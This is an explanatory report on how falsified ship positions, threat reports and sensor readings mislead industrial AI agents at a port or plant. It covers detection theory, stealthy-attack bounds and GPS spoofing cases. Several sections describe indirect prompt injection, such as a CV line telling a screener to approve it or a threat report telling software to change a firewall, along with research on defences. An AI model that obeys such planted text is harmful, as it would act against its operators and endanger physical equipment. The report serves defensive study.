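# Manipulation of the Ship Positions, Threat Reports and Sensor Readings That Industrial AI Agents Act On

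## What industrial AI agents read and how false input reaches them

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, for example by operating a refinery's valves, a power grid's breakers or a port's pumps and cranes. The term covers industrial control systems, building automation, transport systems and the equipment that controls entry to a site, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies and researchers have begun to connect AI systems to this equipment. An operational agent is an AI system that reads data about a running operation and recommends or carries out actions on it. Many newer agents use a large language model, a program trained on text that produces its output one fragment at a time.

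An industrial AI agent cannot observe the operation directly. It works from numbers and text, much of it arriving in feeds, continuous streams of data that the agent does not produce. Outsiders can write to some of these feeds, so someone with no physical access to a terminal's pumps may still be able to change the data an agent uses to schedule them, without breaking into the control system.

### A port with a fuel terminal

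At an imaginary port, tankers berth at a jetty and pump diesel through a pipeline into a row of storage tanks. Each tank has a level gauge, and the pipeline has pressure and flow meters. These are sensors, which measure a physical property and send the value to a controller, typically a small industrial computer. The controller compares the value with a target (the set point) and computes a command, which an actuator such as a valve or a motor carries out. NIST calls the whole circuit a control loop. Loops can nest, so that a measurement in one determines the set point of another, and a cycle takes anything from milliseconds to minutes.

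A false measurement inside such a loop has a physical result. Suppose a tank's gauge reads 9 metres of diesel when the real level is 11. The controller, working as designed, keeps the inlet valve open and the tank continues to fill. Critical processes may have a separate safety system that shuts them down when it detects an unsafe condition, but that system also depends on sensors.

Supervisory systems sit above the control loops, collecting measurements from many places and sending commands back from a central point. Operators use screens called human-machine interfaces to see the current state and history of the process and to change set points. Some OT has no closed loop. NIST gives the example of a door that raises an alarm when someone forces it, after which a guard goes to look. An agent that reads the alarm and dispatches the response would close the loop without any rewiring.

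Engineers commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue model, whose levels run from the physical process up to the company's offices. The table follows the version in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight partner agencies. This report adds the port examples.

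| Purdue level | Equipment | In the port | Example AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Tank gauges, flow meters, valves | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | The controller on each tank | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or balance loads |
| 2, local supervisory | Supervisory control systems, operator screens | The terminal's control room | Early warning of equipment trouble |
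| 3, site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past readings), production management systems | Records for the whole terminal | Predicting maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, enterprise and business networks | Office and corporate systems | Berth planning, billing, security monitoring | Language models and agents for business processes, threat detection across office and OT data |

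According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from lower levels. NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot reach a tank controller at level 1. A one-way gateway is stricter and lets data out but not in.

These barriers block commands but don't check whether the data going up is true. A one-way gateway passes a false tank level as easily as a correct one. If an agent in the office network then uses that level to plan the pumping schedule, an operator at level 2 who follows the schedule carries the error back down. Ship positions and threat reports come from outside the hierarchy.

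### Three feeds and who can write to them

The port's planners follow approaching ships through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio broadcast in which ships report identity, position, speed and course. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, requires it on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on other voyages, and passenger ships of any size. The last deadline for fitting it was the end of 2004, according to IMO's *AIS transponders*. A ship under way sends a report every 2 to 10 seconds and identifies itself only by a number written into the message. Nothing authenticates this number, so any AIS transmitter can send well-formed reports in the name of any ship. The threat model in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), a paper on telling ships' transmitters apart by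 quirks of their hardware, starts from this lack of authentication.

The position in the message can also be false without anyone tampering with AIS. GPS spoofing sends a receiver counterfeit satellite signals that make it compute a false position or time. The crew can notice jamming, which only blocks the signal, but a spoofed receiver appears to work normally. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ship's navigation system then computes the wrong position and passes it to the AIS transponder, which broadcasts it to nearby ships and monitoring services. The paper uses "self-spoofing" for cases in which the receiver on board computes correctly and somebody deliberately falsifies the AIS messages. An agent in the port receives the same kind of message in both cases, but an outside transmitter shifts the reported positions of many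 ships in an area at once, while self-spoofing shifts only one ship's.

Honest mistakes are also common. Crews type some AIS fields by hand, including destination, estimated time of arrival and draught (how deep the ship sits in the water). Ports use these to plan berths and pilots, and a wrong draught matters when a deep ship can enter only on a high tide. In a proposal to the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), the 27 EU member states, the European Commission and six industry bodies report on 2,115 arrivals at Rotterdam. Only 37% of the ships gave the port's standard code as their destination, and the rest used more than 30 other identifiers. The time zone was uncertain for every reported arrival time, and most ships did not state the unit of their draught. A port agent that treated each irregular entry as an attack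 would therefore reject most of the honest traffic into Rotterdam, and a deliberately false entry can pass as an ordinary mistake.

Threat intelligence, the second feed, consists of shared reports and lists describing attackers, their methods and the addresses or files linked to them. NIST's *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2016) lists several kinds: indicators, such as the network address of an attacker's server or the fingerprint of a malicious file; descriptions of attackers' behaviour; short security alerts; longer prose reports; and recommended settings for security tools. Sharing lets one organisation's detection become another's prevention, a phrase the guide borrows from the security specialist Tony Sager. In the port, a security agent might read a list of hostile addresses and block each one at the firewall.

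Threat reports come from government agencies, commercial vendors, the open web, social media, technical blogs and hacker forums. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a study of how far language models can automate threat research, counts filtering credible material from noise among the analyst's critical tasks. On AlienVault Open Threat Exchange, a sharing platform, community members contribute the indicators. Language models already read them in at least one test of defensive skill, *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), which checked platform entries against the matching vulnerability records where such records existed. *DISINFOX* (2025) describes how exchanges gather reports from around the world and publish them in standard formats, which each subscriber's own platform extracts automatically. An entry can therefore arrive without any analyst looking at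 it. If a list wrongly includes the address of the firm that maintains the terminal's pumps and the agent blocks that address, it cuts off the maintenance.

Sensor readings are harder for an outsider to falsify, because doing so normally requires access to the site or its network. NIST warns that many OT communication protocols have no authentication at any level and most have no built-in integrity check, so an intruder on the network can alter a reading, replay an old one or impersonate a sensor. People with physical or wireless access to an instrument may be able to change its settings. Some asset management systems, which mainly monitor a plant's instruments, can also change those settings. NIST also lists, among threats to OT, false messages sent to human operators to conceal an attack or distract them from its source.

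Many agents also read telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that a computer system records about itself. The system writes its own logs, but they often record what visitors sent, so part of their content comes from outsiders.

### Reading, judging and acting

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that run computer networks and cloud services, and describes their work as a single loop of reading, reasoning and acting. In the port, an agent might read that a tanker is 40 nautical miles out and making 10 knots, calculate that it will arrive in four hours, find a free berth and check that tank 4 has room. It would then book the pilot and issue the pumping schedule, and read the feeds again minutes later.

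How much harm a false position does depends on what the agent may do with its conclusion. Bilal and colleagues model this as a ladder of autonomy, with each rung $k$ defined by three sets:

$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

The first set contains the tools the agent may use to look things up, the second contains the tools it may use to change something, and the third contains the gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks and human approvals. At the lowest level, an assistant only retrieves and summarises. At higher levels, agents propose changes, and at the highest level a controller continuously makes changes and verifies the results. The survey finds comparatively strong evidence for read-only assistance and diagnosis, and much less complete evidence for agents that execute changes.

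For process plants, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write the cycle out precisely enough to mark where false input gets in. Their agent helps a plant recover from faults such as a blocked pipe. Conventional controllers keep the low-level loops, and the language model only proposes. At each step $t$ the software assembles a prompt, the model draws a candidate action from it, and a separate validator accepts or rejects the action:

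$$p_t = \Phi(x_t, f_t, R(K, x_t, f_t), h_t), \qquad \hat a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p_t), \qquad z_t = V(x_t, \hat a_t, K, M)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the plant, $f_t$ describes the detected fault, and $h_t$ holds the reasons for earlier rejections. $R$ retrieves the relevant parts of $K$, a store of knowledge about the plant. The model, with parameters $\theta$, must choose from a list of admissible actions. $M$ is either a table of permitted transitions or a digital twin, a simulation of the plant. After a rejection the software tries again, and if it reaches a fixed limit on attempts, an engineered safety fallback takes over.

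In a real plant, $x_t$ can only be the state that the instruments report, so their readings are the obvious entry point for false input. Errors in those readings carry over to $f_t$, because fault detection uses the same instruments. An attacker can also change $K$ by altering the stored documents, or $\theta$ by corrupting the training data.

The same $x_t$ feeds both the prompt and the validator. In the tank 4 example, the gauge shows 9 metres but the true level is 11, and the agent proposes another delivery. The digital twin copies the reported state, simulates the delivery from 9 metres, and accepts it because the tank appears to have room. The validator is good protection against a model that invents a valve or asks for an impossible temperature, the errors Vyas and colleagues had in mind. It gives no independent protection against a false reading, because it starts from that reading.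 Their framework does allow for monitoring after the action has begun, when software compares the live process with the predicted one. The difference between a reported value and the value a model of the process predicts, called the residual, can expose a false reading that does not change as the physics requires.

### Planted instructions and false content

Bad input can affect an agent in two ways, one of which depends on a weakness of language models. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this weakness in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Developers join their own instructions and untrusted material into a single prompt, then treat the response as if the model had kept the two apart. The model doesn't separate them, because it only predicts the next fragment of text from the sequence before it. In SQL injection,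 an old attack on databases, text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent that attack completely because a database can enforce the difference between a command and a value. He argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the same way, because a language model has no such difference to enforce.

In indirect prompt injection, the kind that concerns feeds, a language model follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. In the port, a threat report could contain a sentence telling whatever software reads it to change the firewall. Vyas and colleagues also call prompt injection a credible threat once a language model reads text from the plant.

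False content is untrue data that contains no instruction but leads a reader to a wrong conclusion. Examples are a report that lists the pump maintenance firm's address as hostile and a tanker's spoofed position. False content can mislead even an agent that takes orders only from its operator. Such an agent would ignore a planted instruction, but it would still block the firm's address, because its operator asked it to block hostile addresses. A conscientious human analyst who believed the report would do the same.

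Planted instructions and false content need different defences. Separating orders from data more strictly, or limiting what an agent may do after reading a stranger's text, addresses planted instructions. The separation does not help against false content, so the agent needs another basis for deciding what to believe. It can cross-check, accepting a report only if it agrees with sources that the same attacker is unlikely to control. It can also use provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and who could have changed it. A prose report can carry both false content and planted instructions, while a tank level is a number and can only be wrong.

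Threat reports are the one case where this distinction is unclear, because they legitimately contain advice. NIST counts recommended tool settings as a type of threat information. If a false report recommends blocking an address and the agent blocks it, the action alone doesn't show whether the agent obeyed the text as a command or judged the recommendation reasonable. To find out, an experimenter has to run the same false report without the recommendation.

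### Source, transit, storage and training

Data can be falsified at the source, in transit or in storage. At the source, counterfeit signals give a ship's receiver a false position, somebody tampers with a gauge, or an author makes up a threat report. In transit, an intruder on the network changes a correct gauge reading before it arrives. In storage, somebody alters a correct value after it arrives. NIST points to the risk to historians, the databases that store plant records, because links between databases can copy these records automatically to other systems, and a badly configured link may let people change data they should not have access to.

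Cryptography helps in only some of these cases. A digital signature on each message would expose a change made in transit and, if the system keeps the signature with the record, a change made in storage. It would also expose forged AIS messages, even though they are false at the source, because the forger lacks the real ship's key. It would not help with the spoofed tanker, because the ship's own transponder would put a valid signature on the false position.

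Run-time input is what the agent reads while it works, and it directly affects the decisions that draw on it. Poisoned training data acts earlier by changing the model itself, and the change carries into every later decision until someone retrains or replaces the model. The same falsification can do both. For example, an altered tank record in the historian is run-time input if an agent consults it, and poisoned training data if engineers later use the archive to train a model that predicts pump failures. The agencies' guidance mentions data poisoning, intentional or inadvertent, only in passing.

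### What changes when no person stands between

People have always acted on false readings and reports, but an agent that acts alone does so faster. A ship that reports every 2 to 10 seconds sends between 8,640 and 43,200 messages in a day under way, far more than a planner could inspect. NIST presents the exchange of threat information at machine speed as a benefit of common formats, but it is a benefit only when the information is true. Faster processing also leaves less time for someone to notice a mistake and retract it, which NIST asks sharing communities to provide for.

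A single false entry can cause many errors when agents act on it. A planner who believes a wrong tank level makes one bad decision and perhaps grows suspicious when the next figures look odd, but an agent may act on the same wrong level at every cycle. When many organisations subscribe to one threat feed, their agents can all make the same mistake within minutes of each other. Bilal and colleagues add that agents interpret information and act on it in a single flow, so a misread dashboard can lead straight to a change that affects a service's availability.

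A sceptical harbour planner may catch false input by knowing that a certain tanker never makes 25 knots, or that a certain blog gets things wrong. The agencies' guidance advises operators to limit active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop, but it also warns that staff who rely on AI can miss what it misses and lose the skill of running equipment by hand. A person's approval is a weaker check than it appears if the approver sees only the agent's summary of the same feed. The operator of tank 4 who looks at a screen showing 9 metres will approve the delivery, just as the validator did. The guidance suggests training staff to check AI output against other instruments or their own senses, which at the terminal could mean having someone climb the tank and measure the level with a tape.

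## What theory says about detecting false data

Measuring a tank with a tape catches a false gauge only when somebody climbs up to do it. Software can check every reading, because the level in a tank depends on what flows in and out. If pumps push diesel into a tank and its gauge doesn't move, the gauge, a flow meter or the tank is at fault. Control engineers build alarms on this idea, and theory gives fairly exact limits on what those alarms can miss.

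### One reading or a running sum

The alarm needs a model that predicts the next reading. Engineers can derive one from physical laws or fit one to past data. For a tank, conservation of volume is enough. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, use a balance of this form:

$$\hat y_{k+1} = y_k + \frac{(Q^{\text{in}}_k - Q^{\text{out}}_k)\,\Delta t}{A}$$

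Here $y_k$ is the level the gauge reports at reading $k$, $Q^{\text{in}}$ and $Q^{\text{out}}$ are the flows in and out, $\Delta t$ is the time between readings and $A$ is the area of the tank's base. The residual is the reported level minus the predicted one, $r_k = y_k - \hat y_k$. For a ship, the model would instead describe how far the ship can move between two position reports.

The residual test looks at one reading at a time and raises an alarm when

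$$|r_k| > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, also remembers earlier residuals. It adds up their sizes, subtracts a fixed allowance $\delta$ at every reading, and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_k = \max(0,\ S_{k-1} + |r_k| - \delta)$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S_k$ exceeds its own threshold $T$, then resets $S_k$ to zero. Engineers set the allowance slightly above the average size of the residual in normal operation, so that ordinary noise does not build up in the sum.

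For example, a tank with a base of 10 square metres might receive 12 cubic metres an hour and release 8 while its gauge reports a constant level. The tank gains 1 cubic metre every 15 minutes, which raises the real level by 0.10 m. The table shows the results of both tests, with $\tau$ = 0.15 m for the residual test, and $\delta$ = 0.03 m and $T$ = 0.25 m for CUSUM.

| Reading | Real rise so far | Size of residual | Residual test (alarm above 0.15 m) | Running sum | CUSUM (alarm above 0.25 m) |
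|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (15 min) | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | No alarm | 0.07 m | No alarm |
| 2 (30 min) | 0.20 m | 0.10 m | No alarm | 0.14 m | No alarm |
| 3 (45 min) | 0.30 m | 0.10 m | No alarm | 0.21 m | No alarm |
| 4 (60 min) | 0.40 m | 0.10 m | No alarm | 0.28 m | Alarm |

The residual test never sets off the alarm, however long the tank fills, because the model starts each prediction from the last reported level, which is itself false, so the residual stays at 0.10 m. Engineers could instead run the model forward from an old, trusted reading. The gap would then grow to 0.20 m by the second reading and set off the alarm, but small meter errors would also accumulate. An inlet meter that reads 1% high would push the prediction off by about 0.29 m in a day, and the alarm would sound even if nobody had tampered with the data.

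Lowering the residual test's threshold to 0.09 m would catch this gauge at once but would cause false alarms. If ordinary errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03 m, the test would raise a false alarm about once in 370 readings, which is once every four days for one tank and about five times a day for a terminal with 20. It would still miss a frozen gauge on a tank that fills half as fast, because each residual would be only 0.05 m. In that case, the running sum would gain 0.02 m per reading and raise the alarm at the 13th reading, after three and a quarter hours.

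### How much an undetected attacker can do

Urbina and colleagues consider an attacker much better informed than one who simply freezes a gauge. This attacker knows the model, the test and the thresholds, and always stays just below the alarm. The detection rate is then zero by definition, so it can't be used to compare tests. They instead compare tests by how far the attacker can push the reported value from the real one in a given time.

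Under the residual test, the attacker can add an error of $\tau$ at every reading, without limit. CUSUM allows one larger push, until the sum reaches its threshold, and after that only the allowance $\delta$ per reading. Over $n$ readings the total undetected deviation is therefore at most

$$n\tau \ \text{ for the residual test}, \qquad T + n\delta \ \text{ for CUSUM}.$$

For the example tank over eight hours, or 32 readings, the bound is 4.80 m under the residual test and 1.21 m under CUSUM. The real level rises by only 3.20 m, so the residual test allows a false gauge to hide the whole rise. Under CUSUM the gauge has to show a rise of about 2 m, and a planner or agent would see the tank filling. A patient attacker can still succeed, because the CUSUM bound also grows with time, though slowly. A tape measurement once a shift would reset the bound.

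Tightening the settings shrinks both bounds but causes more false alarms. Urbina and colleagues therefore plot the worst undetected deviation per unit of time against the average time between false alarms, and prefer the test that allows less deviation for the same rate of false alarms. They use time between alarms instead of a percentage because an operator can easily judge one false alarm an hour, but can't interpret a rate of 0.1% without knowing how often the test runs and how rare attacks are. Their survey of earlier work found that the vast majority of papers used the test without memory. In their own trials, including one on a water-treatment testbed, the running-sum test limited the damage better.

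They leave open what should happen after an alarm, which designers must decide for any agent that acts on alarms. One option from their earlier work is to ignore the suspect sensor and rely on the model alone for a while. Designers would then have to show that the switch is safe when the alarm is false, since halting a tanker's discharge at every false alarm also does damage.

### Errors that agree with one another

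The tank check works only if the flow meters are accurate. If they were also falsified to show equal flows in and out, the model would predict a constant level, the frozen gauge would match it, and the residual would be zero in both tests. More generally, Urbina and colleagues say that an attacker who controls all sensors and actuators can put the plant in any state while every reading looks as expected.

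A result about power grids shows that an attacker may need far less than that. Grid operators need to know the state of the network, chiefly the voltage angles at the points where lines meet, and they calculate it from meters elsewhere. They install more meters than there are unknowns, so that the surplus can expose a faulty one. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the usual check. Software finds the state $\hat x$ that best fits the list of readings $z$, uses a matrix $H$ that describes the grid to calculate what the meters should show in that state, and raises an alarm if the overall mismatch is too large:

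$$\lVert z - H\hat x \rVert > \tau$$

Statistics of ordinary meter noise determine the threshold for whatever false-alarm rate the operators accept.

Liu and colleagues proved that errors consistent with the grid model pass this test, which measures whether the meters agree with one another under that model. If the errors together look like a change that the grid could really have undergone, the mismatch is the same size as with the original readings, and the error in the calculated state can have any size. Engineers had assumed that bad readings produce a large mismatch, which is usually true of broken meters because their errors are not coordinated.

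The attacker in this theorem must know the configuration of the grid, which is normally hard to obtain, and alter the readings of several meters before the software uses them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong requirements. Still, in their simulation of a 300-node test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually shift one chosen value by altering only 10 meters. Their proof covers the simplified linear model of power flow, which operators use because the full equations are slow to solve on large networks.

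The theorem also suggests protecting some of the meters. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) showed that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect such errors. Basic measurements come from a minimal set of meters whose readings determine the whole state. If those readings are accurate, any false state contradicts at least one of them and produces a residual. If the protected meters leave part of the state undetermined, a consistent error in that part can go undetected.

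In the 300-node grid, that means securing roughly 300 of the 1,122 meters. Which meters are protected also matters, because securing 300 in one region would leave the rest of the grid open to attack. Operators can also verify selected state variables independently. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) gives fast methods for choosing which meters to protect and where to place secure phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly. These units commonly take their time from GPS, so securing one also requires securing its clock.

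### Why independence matters

Cross-checking applies the same idea to sources that no single equation connects, such as a ship's broadcast, a harbour radar and a pilot's report. Suppose that three sources are each wrong 5% of the time and that their errors are independent. All three are wrong together in

$$0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.000125$$

of cases, or about once in 8,000. Now suppose that all three take their position from one satellite signal and are wrong only when that signal is. They are then wrong together 5% of the time, once in 20, and the extra sources have added nothing. A port could easily make this mistake. The tanker's AIS message, the position its captain reads out over the radio and the map on a tracking website look like three sources, but all of them may come from one GPS receiver.

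Even partial dependence between sources makes them much more likely to be wrong together. If three sources are each wrong once in 20 cases, and a tenth of each source's errors come from a shared cause, all three are wrong together about once in 200 cases. That would happen once in 8,000 cases if their errors were independent, and once in 20 if they shared every error. Safety engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures*, cites a calculation for a system of three components. To meet the system's reliability target, each component could have a failure probability of 0.018 if they failed independently, but it had to be below 0.005 once the calculation allowed for shared causes.

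Even sources that share no equipment can fail together, because they face the same conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, carry over an equation from research on software reliability. For two sources A and B,

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = Q_A Q_B + \operatorname{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

where $\theta_A$ is A's chance of being wrong in a particular situation, $Q_A$ is the average of that chance over all situations, and the covariance measures how far the two sources find the same situations difficult. Imagine a port where each of two sources is wrong 1% of the time on nine days out of ten, and 41% of the time on the tenth day, when there is interference nearby. Each has an average error of 5%. On any given day their errors are independent, yet over all days they are wrong together 1.7% of the time, or once in 59 cases instead of the once in 400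 that multiplying the averages would suggest.

The covariance can also be negative, when one source is strong where the other is weak, and Littlewood and Strigini advise designers to look for such pairs instead of taking the two best sources. A radar that is wrong 15% of the time, for reasons unrelated to satellites, would complement a GPS receiver better than a second receiver on the same signal. The radar and the first receiver would be wrong together in 0.75% of cases, compared with up to 5% for the two receivers.

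Even the figure of once in 8,000 is too optimistic when there is an adversary. The 5% comes from counting errors in ordinary operation, where bad weather and broken equipment occur by chance. Attackers choose their moment and method, and they will prefer whatever defeats all the sources at once. In the example with interference, an attacker who can cause it can do so every day instead of one day in ten, which raises the chance that both sources are wrong to 17%. Accidental errors also tend to disagree with one another, which alerts anyone comparing the sources, whereas a forger makes the false data agree. A method that has worked once will probably work again, so successive errors are no longer independent.

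The calculation is still useful, mainly for comparing designs. Littlewood and Strigini report that many security specialists distrust probabilities for deliberate acts. They reply that a system's owner is uncertain about what attackers will do, and that probability expresses this uncertainty even when each attack is planned. They suggest measuring each defence separately against each type of attack, because attackers control the mixture of attacks that determines an overall average. For a port, this would mean estimating how often each source is wrong under GPS spoofing, under a forged AIS message and under ordinary equipment failure, and multiplying the probabilities only within each case.

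Requiring more sources to agree makes an agent harder to deceive but stops it more often. If three independent sources are each wrong 5% of the time, an agent that acts only when all three agree will have to stop or ask a person in about one case in seven, even with no attacker. If it accepts any two that agree, it will stop less often, but at least two of the sources will be wrong in about one case in 140, and an attacker has to falsify only two.

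### Whether a language model can keep orders apart from data

All these tests assume that the agent treats a reading as data and not as an instruction. In December 2025, David C argued for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a language model can't be guaranteed to do this with text, because it doesn't enforce a separation between commands and values as a database does. Programmers use that separation in parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately. Developers can train a language model to prefer its operator's instructions, or mark which parts of its input are data, but in his view these measures try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

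David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he expects that nobody can fully fix it in a language model, so he says designers should use conventional code to limit what a fooled model can do. He adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

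His description fits ordinary language models well. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal states of several models and found that they judge where a text comes from by its style more than by its label. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the argument into a theorem. Their starting point is that a model converts each fragment of text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and that a word gets the same embedding whether it stands in an order or in a document. The lowest possible error rate for guessing from a representation whether it came from a trusted source is

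$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when trusted and untrusted text look identical inside the model to 1 when they never overlap. A distance of 0.9 would still leave the best possible guesser wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside such a model can guarantee that untrusted text controls its actions solely through its meaning. Training covers a finite number of phrasings, and an attacker has unlimited others.

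The proof is narrower than its title suggests. It rules out a guarantee but does not show that a given model will fail, and the same objection applies to any system that learns from examples. Each layer of a model mixes in the context around a word, so Pant and colleagues have to assume that trusted and untrusted text still overlap after this mixing. They support the assumption with measurements on one small model. Their theorem does not cover models with separate channels for trusted and untrusted text, or systems in which a program outside the model authorises each action.

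Researchers have begun to build such channels. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each word two embeddings, one for instructions and a rotated one for data. The software around the model decides which applies, so a document cannot mark its own text as instructions. On one set of planted instructions, the average attack success rate across several models fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, but on a harder set it fell only from 45% to 36%.

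*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary between trusted and untrusted text in the model's attention, the mechanism that decides how much each earlier fragment influences the next one. A model has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head learned how much weight to give untrusted text. Heads that mainly follow instructions could give it little weight while others still used it. To test the defence, Shilov and colleagues trained a second model to write planted instructions that would fool the target. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B without the defence, a fixed collection of planted instructions had never worked, but the trained attacker succeeded in 97% of trials. With the defence, the highest success rate was 10%. On Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the defence reduced the rate from 99% to 1%.

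In the same tests, the rotated embeddings left GPT-OSS-20B almost unable to use tools, which would make it of little use as an agent in a port. An attacker with full access to the model's internals still defeated the attention method, although reaching a 50% success rate took about three times as much computing. Shilov and colleagues concede that no finite set of trials can prove security, because attackers adapt once they have seen the defence.

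David C's premise is therefore too broad if it covers every possible language model, since designers can add a boundary that helps a great deal. His comparison with databases holds up better, because a parameterised query stops injected commands every time, whereas even the best of these boundaries only makes attacks harder and less likely to succeed. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns more generally that when separation is only probabilistic, an attacker can run an automated search for inputs that break it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that developers typically cannot provably enforce the existing definitions of separation.

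Some tasks also need the boundary inside the model to be open. Shilov and colleagues mention installing a software package, where the agent has to follow a stranger's instructions. The same is true of a security agent that acts on the advice in threat reports. Someone still has to decide which reports deserve that trust, because the boundary cannot be used to tell them apart.

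## Case reports of falsified ship positions

The published cases of false ship positions fall into three groups that look much the same on a tracking map. In GPS spoofing, a real ship broadcasts a false position because its receiver was deceived. In self-spoofing, it does so because somebody falsified its messages. A phantom track consists of messages that somebody made up while the real vessel was in port or in another ocean.

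| | GPS spoofing | Self-spoofing | Phantom track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where false data enters | The ship's satellite receiver | The ship's own AIS messages | A transmitter or data feed with no link to the ship |
| What the crew sees | A wrong position on its own chart | The right position | Nothing, unless it looks up its own ship online |
| Usual trace on the map | Several ships jump or bunch together | One ship freezes, appears twice or changes name | A plausible voyage |
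| What exposed it in these cases | Radar, paper charts, other receivers nearby | Contradictory messages, sightings at sea | Satellite images, webcams, the navies themselves |

### Receivers deceived by false signals

On 22 June 2017 the master of a ship near the Russian port of Novorossiysk reported to the US Coast Guard Navigation Center that its GPS was 25 nautical miles off. Dana Goward, who heads the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS, published their exchange in *Mass GPS Spoofing Attack in Black Sea?* (Goward, 2017). The Coast Guard found no satellite fault, space weather or test that could explain the error, and advised the master to check for software updates. He replied that his equipment had passed several self-tests and that all the ships around him, more than 20, had the same problem, which three had confirmed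 by radio. For a few days GPS had placed his ship on land near Gelendzhik airport, while the receiver showed the position as safe to within 100 metres.

He also sent a photograph of a paper chart marked with the real position and the GPS position, and another of a radar screen with many AIS contacts but no matching radar echoes, which suggests that other ships were broadcasting false positions too. The receiver's diagnostics showed its antenna 39 metres under water and the same high signal strength for every satellite, although signal strength normally varies because satellites are at different heights in the sky. Its word error rate, the share of garbled data, was 97%, while less than 10% is normal.

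Official descriptions of the incident became more certain over the summer. MARAD's *2017-005A-Black Sea-GPS Interference* (2017), an alert from the US Maritime Administration, called it unconfirmed. On 18 July the Coast Guard still described the report as uncorroborated, in an article reposted in RNTF's *Do you know how to report a GPS disruption?* (2017). By September MARAD said that more than 20 other vessels had reported the same interference, according to RNTF's *US MARAD* (2017). That number matches the master's, which he based on three radio calls and what he saw on his screens, so it may come from him alone. The radar photograph is better evidence because it does not depend on what anyone told him.

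NDU Press (2024), the publisher of the US National Defense University, identifies the ship as the M/V Atria and calls this the first large-scale public case of GPS spoofing in marine transport. Goward only assumed that Russia was behind it. *Above Us Only Stars*, a later report by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates security threats with public data, attributed patterns of false signals in Russia, Crimea and Syria to the Russian state. Near Gelendzhik, C4ADS looked for sites with a clear line of sight to the affected ships. The German broadcaster DW reported that only one facility, at Cape Idokopas, had a line of sight to more than 98% of the receivers. The attribution to Russia is a reasonable inference about a long series of incidents, but it does not identify who was transmitting in the week of the master's report.

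Unlike the Black Sea ship, which came to no harm, the 304-metre container ship MSC Antonia ran aground on 10 May 2025 near the Eliza Shoals off Jeddah. It was on its way from Marsa Bashayer in Sudan. Nobody was hurt, but the salvage took more than five weeks and the damage ran to millions of dollars, according to an article by the maritime security researcher Anna Raymaker that Georgia Tech (2026) republished.

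Several maritime data companies blamed interference within days of the MSC Antonia's grounding. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Windward, which uses AI to analyse ship movements, had done so by 13 May. Lloyd's List Intelligence pointed to large jumps in the ship's AIS track, one of which put the ship some 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). Pole Star Global identified a consistent cluster of positions and attributed stray ones further south to interference. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) quotes the company's analyst calling this "jamming", but the analyst then describes fake signals that the receiver takes as genuine, which is spoofing. The day before the grounding, UK Maritime Trade Operations, which warns merchant ships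 for the British government, had received several matching reports of GPS interference in the Red Sea.

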